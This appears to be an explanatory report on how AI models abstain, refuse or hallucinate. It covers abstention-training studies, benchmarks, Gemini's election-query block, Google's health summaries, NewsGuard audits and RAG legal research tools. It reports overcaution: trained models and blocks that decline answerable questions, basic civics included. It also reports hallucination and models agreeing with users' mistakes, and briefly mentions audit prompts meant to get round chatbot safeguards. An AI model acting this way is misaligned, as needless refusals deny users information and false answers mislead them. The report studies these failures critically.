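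*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the failures, based on ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before a model writes its first word, it gives every possible word a score. Nguyen and colleagues subtracted the highest score among words that begin an abstention from the highest score among words that begin an answer. The sign of this margin matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases. The margin tended to be lower for unanswerable questions, but on average it was still positive, favoring an answer, for 27% of them.

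Nguyen and colleagues could trace the margin to particular components because each component of the model contributes separately to the final scores. They trained an adjustable gate on each one and looked for components that stayed on when training pushed them to switch off, or stayed off when it pushed them to switch on. About 5% of components mattered. Those that favour answering generally act in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining act later, often too weakly to reverse the decision.

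Moderately amplifying the late components reduced wrongly answered unanswerable questions from 30% to 20%, but raised abstentions on answerable questions from 32% to 42%. Even with thousandfold amplification, the model still answered many unanswerable questions. A small classifier that used each component's contribution separately worked better, raising correct decisions from 69% to 81% and cutting abstentions on answerable questions from 32.0% to 12.7%. The model therefore lost useful information when it added the contributions into one total.

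Semantic entropy averaged about 0.53 on the same detection task, barely above chance, because a model can give the same answer to an unanswerable question every time. The classifier detects a different kind of error from an agreement test, though. Nguyen and colleagues studied only questions that have no answer or lack the necessary information, so their results do not show whether the same circuit fails when a model gives the wrong date for a real event.

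### AA-Omniscience

Companies rarely publish how they train their leading models to abstain, so outside tests are the main evidence of how well this training works. The AA-Omniscience benchmark covers 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues chose these six domains partly because they account for 44% of US wages. The benchmark had 6,000 questions when it launched in November 2025. An automated system based on GPT-5 wrote them from authoritative sources and filtered them for difficulty and ambiguity.

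Each question has a short, exact answer. For a question on the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, the reference answer is 24.8, so 25 counts as partly correct and 28.0 as wrong. Models have no search or other tools. Their instructions tell them to admit when they do not know, adding that "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". A second model grades the replies. Most chatbots face an easier setting because they can search the web, but a model still has to recognise a gap in its knowledge before it can decide to search.

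At launch, only three of 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones, so a model that always abstained would have come fourth. A low hallucination rate can also be misleading. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest, at 26%, compared with 81% for GPT-5 at high effort, but Haiku answered only 16% of questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 39%. These figures imply that Haiku gave wrong answers to about 22% of questions and GPT-5 to about 49%, so well over half of the answers each model gave were wrong. Haiku abstained far more often, but the answers it did give were no more likely to be right.

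Very small models can have very low hallucination rates. In a later set of results, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, which has about one billion parameters, as having the lowest rate, at 1%. A model of that size knows few of the answers to expert questions, so it must have declined to answer almost all of them.

In those results, Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first on net score. Astra scored 44 at high effort, one point ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%, and Astra was not in the top three for accuracy, so Astra led by giving fewer wrong answers.

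Version 1.1 followed in October 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it has 3,000 questions. The firm removed saturated questions (those that nearly all strong models now answer) and the 600 it had published, corrected faulty questions and added new ones. Most models therefore score lower on the new version, and scores from the two versions are not comparable.

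In early December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first at maximum effort, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The difference implies 12% wrong answers, leaving 9% for abstentions and partly correct answers. The hallucination rate is therefore about 57%. When Fable 5.2 does not know the answer, it guesses more often than not, but it seldom lacks the answer. About 13% of the answers it gives are wrong. (The test used a setting that passes some requests to another Claude model on safety grounds, so the result belongs to the combined system.)

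Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort had the lowest hallucination rates, both 4%. The three highest net scores were 67, 65 and 64, all from Fable 5.2 at different effort settings. A model with a 4% hallucination rate would need about 66% right answers to reach a net score of 64. Neither Gemini model scored that high, so each answered at most about two thirds of the questions correctly, and between 1% and 4% wrongly. Leaving partly correct answers aside, each therefore answered at most about 67% of the questions, compared with 91% for Fable.

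Which kind of model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a model with a 4% hallucination rate answers 60% of questions correctly. It answers 1.6% wrongly (4% of the other 40%) and abstains on the rest. Compared with Fable, it gives up 19 right answers per hundred questions to avoid about 10 wrong ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a right answer does good. The model may still be no better than Fable at choosing when to abstain. The published scores can't settle this because they give only one point on each model's risk-coverage curve.

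Changes between versions of the same model show knowledge and abstention moving separately:

- Google's Gemini 3 Pro and its successor Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost equal accuracy, 56% and 55%. The net scores that Artificial Analysis published in early 2026 were 16 and 33, which means that wrong answers fell from about 40% of questions to 22%. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* put the fall in the hallucination rate at 38 percentage points.
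- Claude Fable 5.1 improved on Fable 5's accuracy, from 65.4% to 67.2%, but its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%, as Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September. By calculation, it gained about 1.8 right answers and 1.8 wrong answers per hundred questions, and its net score stayed level.
- Claude Opus 5 raised its net score by 7 points over Opus 4.8 while its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

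Gemini 3.1 Pro is the clearest example of better abstention, since its knowledge hardly changed. The two Claude models answered more often when unsure, but Opus 5 still did better overall because it had more knowledge.

### Differences between subjects

Rankings also change with the subject. At launch, Jackson and colleagues found Claude 4.1 Opus ahead in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 led in business, and xAI's Grok 4 led in health and in science and mathematics. A smaller model, Grok 4 Fast, came seventh in science and mathematics but sixteenth overall.

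In its current chart of net scores by domain, Artificial Analysis scales the colours separately for each domain, from the lowest-scoring model to the highest. The colours therefore show which model is best at law, but not whether it is good enough for legal work or whether law is harder than health.

Even the unscaled net score does not show how often a model declines to answer. A model that answers 65% of legal questions correctly and 35% wrongly has a net score of 30, and so does a model that answers 40% correctly and 10% wrongly and declines the other half. Seeing where abstention narrows a model's range would require the share of questions it answers in each domain. Jackson and colleagues consider the 600 questions in the original benchmark's published sample too few for reliable results by domain. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries,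 so the benchmark gives little indication of how a model would handle questions about Indonesian tax law, for example.

### Beyond the training questions

Abstention training would be most useful if it taught models a general skill of recognising gaps in their knowledge. The evidence that it does this is mixed and depends on the method.

The clearest failure is R-Tuning on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. In a test by Wei and colleagues, the model solved 83.0% of them before training. After R-Tuning on factual questions, it solved 2.4% and abstained on 91.3%. But ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions also reduced the score, to 16.3%, perhaps because short factual answers taught the model not to work through problems in steps. Some of the abstentions may therefore reflect a loss of ability. After TruthRL training, the model still solved 84.6% of the problems, answered 12.7%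 wrongly and abstained on only 2.7%.

A model can withhold more of the answers it knows on new questions even when the subject stays the same. Altinisik and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B on one set of trivia and tested it on three other sets of factual questions. With knowledge probing, the share of known answers that the model withheld rose from 17% on the original set to between 39% and 58% on the others. With VeriFY, it rose from 6% to between 12% and 19%, although more of the answers VeriFY released were wrong. The training examples also have to suit the model. When Gemma was trained on examples produced by a Qwen model, it abstained on only 1.5% of questions.

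*When Silence Is Golden* (2026) trained small models on questions about facts that change over time and found that the ability to abstain carried over poorly to other kinds of question. Reinforcement learning made the models overconfident on those other questions. Transfer seems to improve with model size. In *You Only Pass Once* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model that learned to abstain on one type of commonsense question caught 85% of the unanswerable questions of another type. Training it on factual questions instead gave 68.2% accuracy on the commonsense test, below the 70.2% it reached without training when the prompt offered abstention as an option.

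Many questions have no correct answer. They may rest on a false premise, ask about the future or leave out necessary information. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tests models on such questions and counts a reply as an abstention if it says "I don't know", expresses enough doubt or points out what is wrong with the question. It found that models trained to reason through a problem at length before answering abstained less well than models without this training.

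Later work mostly supports that result and adds an explanation. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) interrupted reasoning models at intermediate points and measured how likely they were to reply "I don't know". The models often showed signs of recognising that a question was unanswerable, but still gave an answer in the end. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar pattern inside models that had not started writing. The paper's remedy is to monitor these signs and intervene in the reasoning once they pass a threshold.

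The weakness may be fairly easy to change. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) trained Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters on a single unanswerable maths problem, with 32 attempts in each of ten training steps, and found this enough to change when they abstained. One problem can hardly have taught the models much about the limits of their knowledge, so the training probably made them act on a signal they already had. That would also explain why abstention training so often makes models decline questions they could answer, since it shifts their general tendency to abstain.

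*DeclineCraft* (2026) measured that cost in models trained with existing abstention methods, using questions that draw on both supplied documents and the model's own knowledge. Two models trained with Trust-Align abstained correctly on about 89% of unanswerable questions, up from 36% for the smaller model and 57% for the larger. But they attempted only 44% and 43% of the answerable ones.

The questions the models declined were not especially hard, since the smaller model had answered 43% of them correctly before the training and the larger one 52%. By calculation, each model lost about half of the correct answers it could previously give. *DeclineCraft* concludes that such training moves a model along the trade-off between errors and refusals without improving the trade-off. That is true of these models, but they were tested outside the tasks their training was meant for, and TruthRL's results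 on factual questions show that the trade-off can improve.

Some over-refusal comes from the prompt alone. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) collected questions on which models chose "Unknown" when the prompt offered it, then asked them again without that option. The models answered about 66% correctly, compared with 50% expected from guessing. When asked why they had abstained, they described the question as unanswerable in at least 94.6% of cases. Whether these abstentions were mistakes depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns one point, a model with a 66% chance of being right should answer when a wrong answer loses one point, but not when it loses three.

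## Chatbots and search tools that refuse whole subjects

Some chatbots and search tools block an entire subject, which is a cruder defence than training a model to abstain on individual questions. A classifier or word list checks each question before the model writes anything. If the question seems to belong to a blocked subject, the user gets a fixed message or no AI answer. Coverage in that subject falls to zero, even if the model could have answered many of the questions correctly.

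Blocking a subject requires no confidence score or reference documents. It prevents every hallucination on the questions the block detects, but it also withholds every right answer to them. In the earlier example of two subjects, the confidence gate released 165 right answers and 35 wrong ones on the thinly documented subject. Blocking that subject would be better than using the gate only if a wrong answer did more than about 4.7 times as much harm as a right answer did good. On the well-documented subject, where the gate released 435 right answers and 25 wrong ones, the ratio would have to exceed about 17.

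### Election questions in Gemini

In March 2024, Google restricted the election questions that its Gemini chatbot would answer, starting with the United States and India. The company cited "an abundance of caution", as Field reported for CNBC in *Google restricts election-related queries for its Gemini chatbot*. TechCrunch found that Gemini now answered questions about parties, candidates or politicians with a preset message that it was "still learning how to answer this question" and a suggestion to try Google Search. TechCrunch attributed the change to worries that people might misuse the chatbot and that its answers might be inaccurate. In India, Google may also have been responding to the government, which had just told technology firms to get permission before launching new AI models.

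The block let some election questions through and stopped some questions that had little to do with elections. TechCrunch got answers when its questions contained typos. A typo should make little difference to a classifier based on meaning, so Gemini probably relied at least partly on a list of words. Fox News got no answer when it asked whether the southern US border was secure or how the Republican and Democratic parties differ, which is basic civics. After the July 2024 assassination attempt on Donald Trump, Gemini declined to discuss the shooting because of its policy on elections and political figures, according to Fox Business' *Google AI chatbot refuses to answer questions about Trump assassination attempt*.

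A block can also treat two sides of a dispute differently. 404 Media reported in *Google’s Gemini AI Doesn’t Want to Talk About Palestine* that Gemini would not answer "where is Palestine?" but would answer the same question about Israel. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot answered the question about Palestine, although Copilot added a map of Palestine, Texas. Google had not explained Gemini's refusal when the article appeared, so the refusal may have come from a separate block.

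Analytics Insight noted that, a year after the restrictions began, Gemini was still refusing political questions that other chatbots answered. Android Authority's *Censorship* (2025) tested questions in five sensitive areas and found most of Gemini's refusals reasonable but some excessive.

### Health summaries in Google Search

Google's search engine displays AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above many of its results. In January 2026, after an investigation by the Guardian, Google removed them for the search "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and for the same question about "liver function tests". The summaries had listed many numbers without allowing for a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, so someone with liver disease might have mistaken an abnormal result for a normal one and put off seeing a doctor. Two days after the Guardian reported the removal,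 both searches returned short excerpts from ordinary web pages, according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026).

Google had blocked only particular phrases. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) reported that Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, a charity, had pointed out that "lft reference range" still brought up the same summaries. LFT stands for liver function test, and a patient could easily copy the abbreviation from a blood-test report. Unlike Gemini's election block, which had been too broad, this one was too narrow to cover even a single medical question.

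Google told Gizmodo that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and that in many cases the information "was not inaccurate" and was supported by high-quality websites. Both sides could be right, because a range that is correct for one group of patients can mislead another. Removing the summary may not solve this, since the web pages below it may give the same numbers with no more explanation.

It is unclear whether Google later extended the block to other wordings. The company does not comment on individual removals, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*, so outsiders can only find out which searches it blocks by trying them.

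Microsoft has also removed summaries for some searches. In July 2026, the US broadcaster NPR tested search engines and chatbots on false stories spread by foreign governments, and sent Microsoft the searches for which Bing's summaries had failed the test. Those searches no longer produce a summary, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Anyone who repeated the test with the same questions would therefore find fewer false summaries, even if Bing were as likely as before to be wrong on other searches.

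Removing reported examples also does nothing about unreported errors. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that when AI health advice causes harm, no record exists outside the company's platform, so independent researchers cannot measure the consequences. The harm caused by a block is hard to measure for much the same reason. Menczer acknowledges that these systems explain things in plain language at any hour and improve access for people who face language or literacy barriers, but nobody outside the company can count how many such people a block leaves without an answer.

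### When chatbots stopped refusing the news

The best-known figures on what happens when chatbots stop refusing to answer come from NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites and catalogues false stories. In the audits described in NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts choose ten false claims that are spreading online and test every chatbot with three prompts per claim. One prompt asks neutrally about the claim, another assumes that it is true, and the third tries to get the chatbot to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards. Ten chatbots therefore give 300 responses. The analysts class each response as a debunk if it refutes the claim, as misinformation if it repeats the claim (even with a caveat), and otherwise as a non-response.

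NewsGuard's *August 2024 -- AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2024) found that ten chatbots debunked false claims in 51% of responses, repeated them in 18% and gave no real answer in 31%. A year later, the share of non-responses had fallen to 0% and the share repeating false claims had risen to 35%. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) attributes the increase to a "structural tradeoff" in which chatbots gained web search and stopped declining to answer.

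Whether the chatbots got worse depends on how one values a refusal. NewsGuard (2025) acknowledged when it released the results that its broader failure rate, which counts both refusals and false claims, fell from 49% to 35%. A net score of debunks minus false claims barely changed, going from 33 to 30. If each false claim subtracts three points instead of one, the score falls from −3 to −40.

If the refusals were all that had changed, the 31 of every 100 prompts that the chatbots used to decline would have turned into 14 debunks and 17 false claims. That error rate of 55% is about twice the 26% among the prompts they already answered. In that case, the chatbots had been fairly good at declining the questions they were most likely to get wrong.

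But the monthly results vary too much to support that conclusion. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the others.

| Audit | False claims | Non-responses | Debunks | False among answered | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% | 42% | 11 |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% | 33 |
| December 2024 | 40% | 22% | 38% | 51% | −2 |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% | 32 |
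| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% | 55 |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% | 30 |

A comparison that starts and ends one month earlier gives the opposite result. NewsGuard found false claims in 30% of responses in its first audit, in July 2024. Its *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reported 20%, although non-responses had dropped from 29% to 5%. Frequent refusals did not guarantee few errors either. In NewsGuard's *December 2024 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), the chatbots declined more than a fifth of the prompts and still repeated false claims in 40% of responses. The analysts choose only ten claims for each audit, all new, so one or two unusually convincing ones can change the average a lot.

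Results for individual chatbots also weaken the case against removing refusals. Perplexity, a search tool that writes its own answers, debunked every claim in August 2024 but repeated false claims in 47% of responses a year later, according to The Decoder. It had no refusals to remove and had been built around web search, so neither of the two changes NewsGuard describes can explain its decline. By calculation, Perplexity alone accounts for 14 of the 51 additional false responses. Gemini's share of false responses rose from 7% to 17%, while Claude's stayed at 10%, even though Claude too answered every prompt in 2025.

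The non-responses of 2024 had more than one cause. Developers had trained most chatbots to decline news and political questions, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), which is close to blocking a whole subject. But chatbots without web search also had no information about events after their training data ended, and some non-responses occurred for that reason. Web search would have prevented many of these even if every company had kept its policy on political questions.

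Search introduced errors too, because a chatbot that reads the web can find a false story before anyone has corrected it. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, social media users claimed that flight-tracking data showed a Chinese cargo plane secretly flying to Iran. Six days after the claim appeared, NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on it, and six repeated it as fact (Talbot and Olson, 2025, *AI False Claims Monitor*). The flight-tracking site and the airline both denied the story, but the Telegraph and the Australian site News.com.au had reported it. NewsGuard gives News.com.au its highest reliability rating, so restricting the chatbots to reputable sources might not have helped.

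Columbia Journalism Review avoided most of these problems by giving eight AI search tools the same questions in the same period. It tested how well they identified and cited news articles. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more correct answers than the free versions and also more wrong ones, mainly because they declined less often. Copilot declined more questions than it answered. This is better evidence than NewsGuard's that fewer refusals bring more errors, although it concerns citations, not false news stories.

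NewsGuard's audits also can't measure how much useful information refusals withhold, because they test only false claims. A chatbot that rejected every news story, true or false, would get a perfect score. A third of the prompts ask for misinformation. Refusing these is a good response, but NewsGuard counts it as a failure. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the hostile prompts on the grounds that real propagandists use chatbots this way. That justifies including the prompts, but not treating a refusal to write propaganda as a failure to inform. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the results, since it sells data to AI companies and has launched its own AI product.

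In *Risky AI*, Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) report a smaller NewsGuard test that put 20 false claims to three voice assistants in the same three ways. Google's Gemini Live repeated the claims in 14 of 60 responses and ChatGPT Voice in 13. Amazon's Alexa+ repeated none, and often explained why a claim was false. Amazon credits its guardrails and its agreements with news organisations for this result. However, the test included no true claims, so it did not measure how many accurate stories Alexa+ would also have declined to report.

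The audit is now quarterly. In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated false claims in more than 28% of responses, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026). That is within the range of the earlier audits.

### Where a refusal sends the user

When Gemini declined a political question, it told the user to try Google Search. This protects the user only if the search results are more reliable than the answer would have been. A test that NPR ran with NewsGuard in July 2026 suggests that they often are not. The test used 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran, with one neutral and one leading question about each. Six chatbots with web access debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. NPR also compared the worst failures, which were chatbot answers that did not challenge the story at all and pages of search results whose only relevant links repeated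 it. The chatbots failed this way less often than the search engines.

AI summaries in search engines did worse than both. Google's debunked the stories most of the time. Bing withheld summaries for more than half of the searches, but the ones it showed usually failed to debunk the stories. Google and DuckDuckGo objected that such questions are rare and unrepresentative. This is a fair criticism of the overall rates, but it doesn't affect the comparison between chatbots and search, since both faced the same questions.

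Blocking news questions would withhold many correct answers. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots in February 2026 on 2,100 questions about same-day BBC reporting. The best systems got over 90% right on multiple-choice questions and roughly 80% when they had to write their own answers. At 80%, a block would be worthwhile only if a wrong answer did more than four times as much harm as a right answer did good. Every model did worst in Hindi, with 79% right on the multiple-choice questions compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages, so a block may make sense in one language but not in another.

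For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same public-interest questions every day for ten weeks in 2026 and assessed the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. The questions were the sort that Gemini's election block would have blocked, and ranged from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims about the most sensitive subjects.

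The chatbots' confidence was a greater problem. They sometimes presented outdated policies or figures as current. Several also gave a single answer when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Google's liver summaries likewise gave one set of numbers for patients whose normal ranges differ. Someone who follows the wrong country's rules could miss out on a benefit or a vote. But blocking all questions about voting or asylum would also remove the many accurate answers, and some of the others needed only a date or a sentence about where the rule applies.

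### Official data instead of a block

Companies still have good reasons to avoid sensitive subjects. In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for false answers in AI Overviews (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*). A company that is liable for false answers but earns little from each correct one has reason to block more than its users would want. This hurts users most when they have few other ways to get the information, for example when they need a voting rule explained in their own language the day before a deadline. NewsGuard calls a chatbot that avoids news questions "an incomplete product".

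The large companies have mostly moved from refusing election questions to answering some of them from official data. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes supplying ChatGPT with registration deadlines and polling places from Democracy Works, which compiles them with state and local officials. After the polls close, live vote counts come from the Associated Press. Google uses the same two sources in Search and the Gemini app, according to *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026).

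That replaces part of Gemini's old block, but it is unclear from Richardson's announcement whether Gemini still declines questions about candidates. The restrictions had probably loosened by August 2025, when Gemini answered all of NewsGuard's prompts, including some about politics. In NPR's test, it also corrected a false story about the bombing of a Ukrainian monastery. Neither test shows whether Gemini would now compare two US Senate candidates.

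In *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Anthropic argues for answering election questions because accurate and impartial answers can help the democratic process. It tested Claude on 300 harmful election requests, such as producing misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 handled all 600 appropriately, and Sonnet 4.6 handled 99.8%. Because half of the requests were legitimate, a model could not pass by refusing everything. The test measured compliance with Anthropic's usage policy, so it does not show whether Claude's facts about an election were right.

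Claude depends on web search for current facts. In a separate test with more than 600 questions about the US midterm elections, Opus 4.7 searched the web 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 95%. When they did not search, the models presumably relied on their training data, which may predate the list of candidates. For questions about registration or polling places, Claude also displays a link to a Democracy Works site. Official data of this kind can confirm where a polling station is, but there is no such database for checking a candidate's claims about the economy.

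## Legal and government assistants tied to their own documents

Law and government guidance suit this approach better than a candidate's claims about the economy, because the authoritative texts are public. Courts publish their judgments, legislatures publish statutes, and the UK government explains its rules on a single website, GOV.UK. A developer can build an assistant designed to answer only from such a collection and to decline when the collection has nothing on the question. In practice, these assistants still get some covered questions wrong and answer some that their documents don't cover.

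### From a question to a cited answer

GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot for questions about UK government services, is a well-documented example. These steps come from the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) and from DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, a record that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in October 2025:

1. Software filters the website, removing pages that are likely to contain personal data or are unsuitable for a chatbot. This left about 100,000 of more than 700,000 pages.
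2. The software splits each page into passages at its headings and converts every passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. When a question arrives, a language model classifies it, for example as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that guidance might answer.
4. The system converts the question into numbers in the same way and finds the passages whose numbers are closest. A second ranking favours current and authoritative pages.
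5. The language model receives the question and the passages, with instructions to answer only from them and to cite the pages it uses.
6. If the passages cover only part of the question, the model gives a partial answer. If they cover none of it, the model should decline.
7. A language model checks the draft, and the user sees it only if it passes.

Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. DSIT's description of the final check mentions advice, language, tone and quality, but not whether the passages support each claim. Users can check that themselves by following the links under the answer.

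The search can return the wrong passage, or the model can misread the right one. The model can also answer when the passages are insufficient, an easy mistake because a similarity search returns the closest passages even when none is relevant.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) asked Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool named and linked to a real case, but a different judge had written the opinion, which was unpublished and not notable. The search had probably matched the word "judge" and the plaintiff's name, William Luther. A tool that required an exact match on the judge's name would have found nothing and could have reported that.

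### The Stanford test of legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, tested three commercial tools in spring 2024. Lexis+ AI searched LexisNexis's whole repository of cases, statutes and commentary. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research searched Westlaw's cases, statutes and regulations. Ask Practical Law AI, which like Westlaw belongs to Thomson Reuters, searched only a library of about 90,000 guides and other resources written by the company's lawyers. The tools have changed since the tests, so the results are now mainly useful for showing how such systems fail.

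The researchers wrote or collected 202 queries and registered them publicly before the test, so that they could not pick the ones that made the tools look bad:

- 80 were general research questions, including some from practice bar exams.
- 70 concerned a particular jurisdiction or an area where the law had changed.
- 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.
- 22 rested on a false premise. One asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach someone's solar panels.

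People with legal training graded every answer by hand. An answer counted as accurate if it was correct and cited sources that supported it. It counted as incomplete if the tool refused or gave a correct answer without citations. It counted as hallucinated if it contained any false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. Another grader, who had not seen the first grades, re-graded 48 answers and agreed on 85.4% of them.

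The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Practical Law's hallucination rate is as low as that of Lexis+ AI only because it so rarely gave a complete answer. Magesh and colleagues attribute the lack of complete answers to its narrow collection. For instance, a library of guides to legal practice contains little about who wrote a particular opinion in 1994.

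Practical Law gave about half as many hallucinated answers as Westlaw's tool, and about half as many accurate ones. Withholding half of Westlaw's answers at random would have had nearly the same effect. This is not a controlled experiment, because the two tools may differ in more than their documents. But a gap in the collection would plausibly remove answers regardless of whether they would have been right, since the collection can cover hard questions and miss easy ones.

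The tools also failed for different reasons. Magesh and colleagues compared the hallucinated answers with the lists of documents each tool had retrieved and judged what had contributed to each error, allowing for more than one cause.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not apply (wrong court, place or date) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
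| Error in reasoning or reading | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreement with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Lexis+ AI's errors came mostly from its search. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, it relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated term that sounds similar. Better search would help with such errors, but a good legal search can require legal reasoning. For a question about whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, Practical Law retrieved guides to motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, but the issue was negligence.

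Westlaw more often found relevant documents and misread them. Several times it reported the opposite of what a court had decided, or presented one side's argument as the court's ruling. Practical Law made a similar error when it answered that courts still apply the "undue burden" test to abortion laws, a test the Supreme Court abandoned in 2022. All three articles it cited discussed that change, and one had "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title.

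The way Westlaw's tool handled citations may have made some errors harder to spot. The tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that it added citations after writing the answer and left out cases that Westlaw's database flags as no longer good law. If so, the filter removed only the citation when it should have removed the false claim too, and readers had no link to check for the statements most likely to be wrong.

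### What the vendors had promised

LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive had said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Much of the dispute over the test is about what these promises meant. If only an invented case counts as a hallucination, a link to a real case can never be one, and the answer about Judge Wilgarten does not count as one. Magesh and colleagues object that by this standard a tool could cite *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question and still be free of hallucinations.

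LexisNexis released a second version of its tool after the test and said that its promise was "not perfection" but hallucination-free linked citations. That promise is reasonable but much less useful to a lawyer than it sounds, because a quick search is enough to expose an invented case, and the lawyer must still read each real case to check that it supports the claim.

Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to Westlaw's AI tool, so the first version of the study covered only Practical Law. The company granted access after those results came out.

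Some objections to the test itself are stronger. The researchers chose difficult questions, and they acknowledge that the results do not estimate how often lawyers get hallucinated answers in ordinary use. Only the companies know what their customers ask. The grading also penalizes long answers, since one false statement fails an answer. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Practical Law.

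The study found fewer hallucinations in the legal tools than in GPT-4, the general model used for comparison. However, GPT-4 had no documents, and its prompt told it not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary". A fairer comparison would have let it abstain. Even with GPT-4 at this disadvantage, when Westlaw and Practical Law did answer, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

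### Legal tools since 2025

By July 2025, legal tools and a general chatbot with web search were about equally accurate in one large test. *VLAIR*, a report by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, compared three legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT and with lawyers who did not use generative AI. Law firms supplied 200 questions with reference answers, and lawyers and law librarians graded the responses without knowing who or what had written them. On the questions they answered, the legal tools averaged 80% for accuracy, and so did ChatGPT. The lawyers scored lower than every AI product, partly because their shorter answers left out parts of the reference answers.

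The legal tools scored six points higher than ChatGPT on average for citing relevant and valid law. ChatGPT did better only on questions that required the most recent information, because it could search the open web. Legal tools often search only their own databases. This restriction improved their citations overall but made them worse where the law had just changed.

Few questions went unanswered. Midpage left the most unanswered, because it could not find the right documents for eight and had technical failures on three. Together these were about 5% of the questions, far below Practical Law's 62% in 2024. ChatGPT also failed to find the right documents for eight questions, but it often said so and then answered from its training, which a tool restricted to its own documents cannot do. Those answers sometimes earned partial credit.

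These results do not prove that the problems of 2024 have gone away. Each question included an instruction on which jurisdiction to search, which would have prevented some of the errors that Magesh and colleagues found. Scores averaged 14 points lower on the 14 questions involving more than one jurisdiction.

Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that the largest companies are also missing. Vals AI publishes scores only for vendors that choose not to withdraw beforehand, and at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025).

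*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test that reused many of the Stanford questions. It tested general models in three-turn conversations about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Outside programming, the models had to cite a source for each factual claim. A separate system then picked out individual claims, opened the cited sources and checked whether they supported the claims. The table shows the share of claims that failed this check, without and with web search.

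| Model | Legal cases | Research papers | Medical guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
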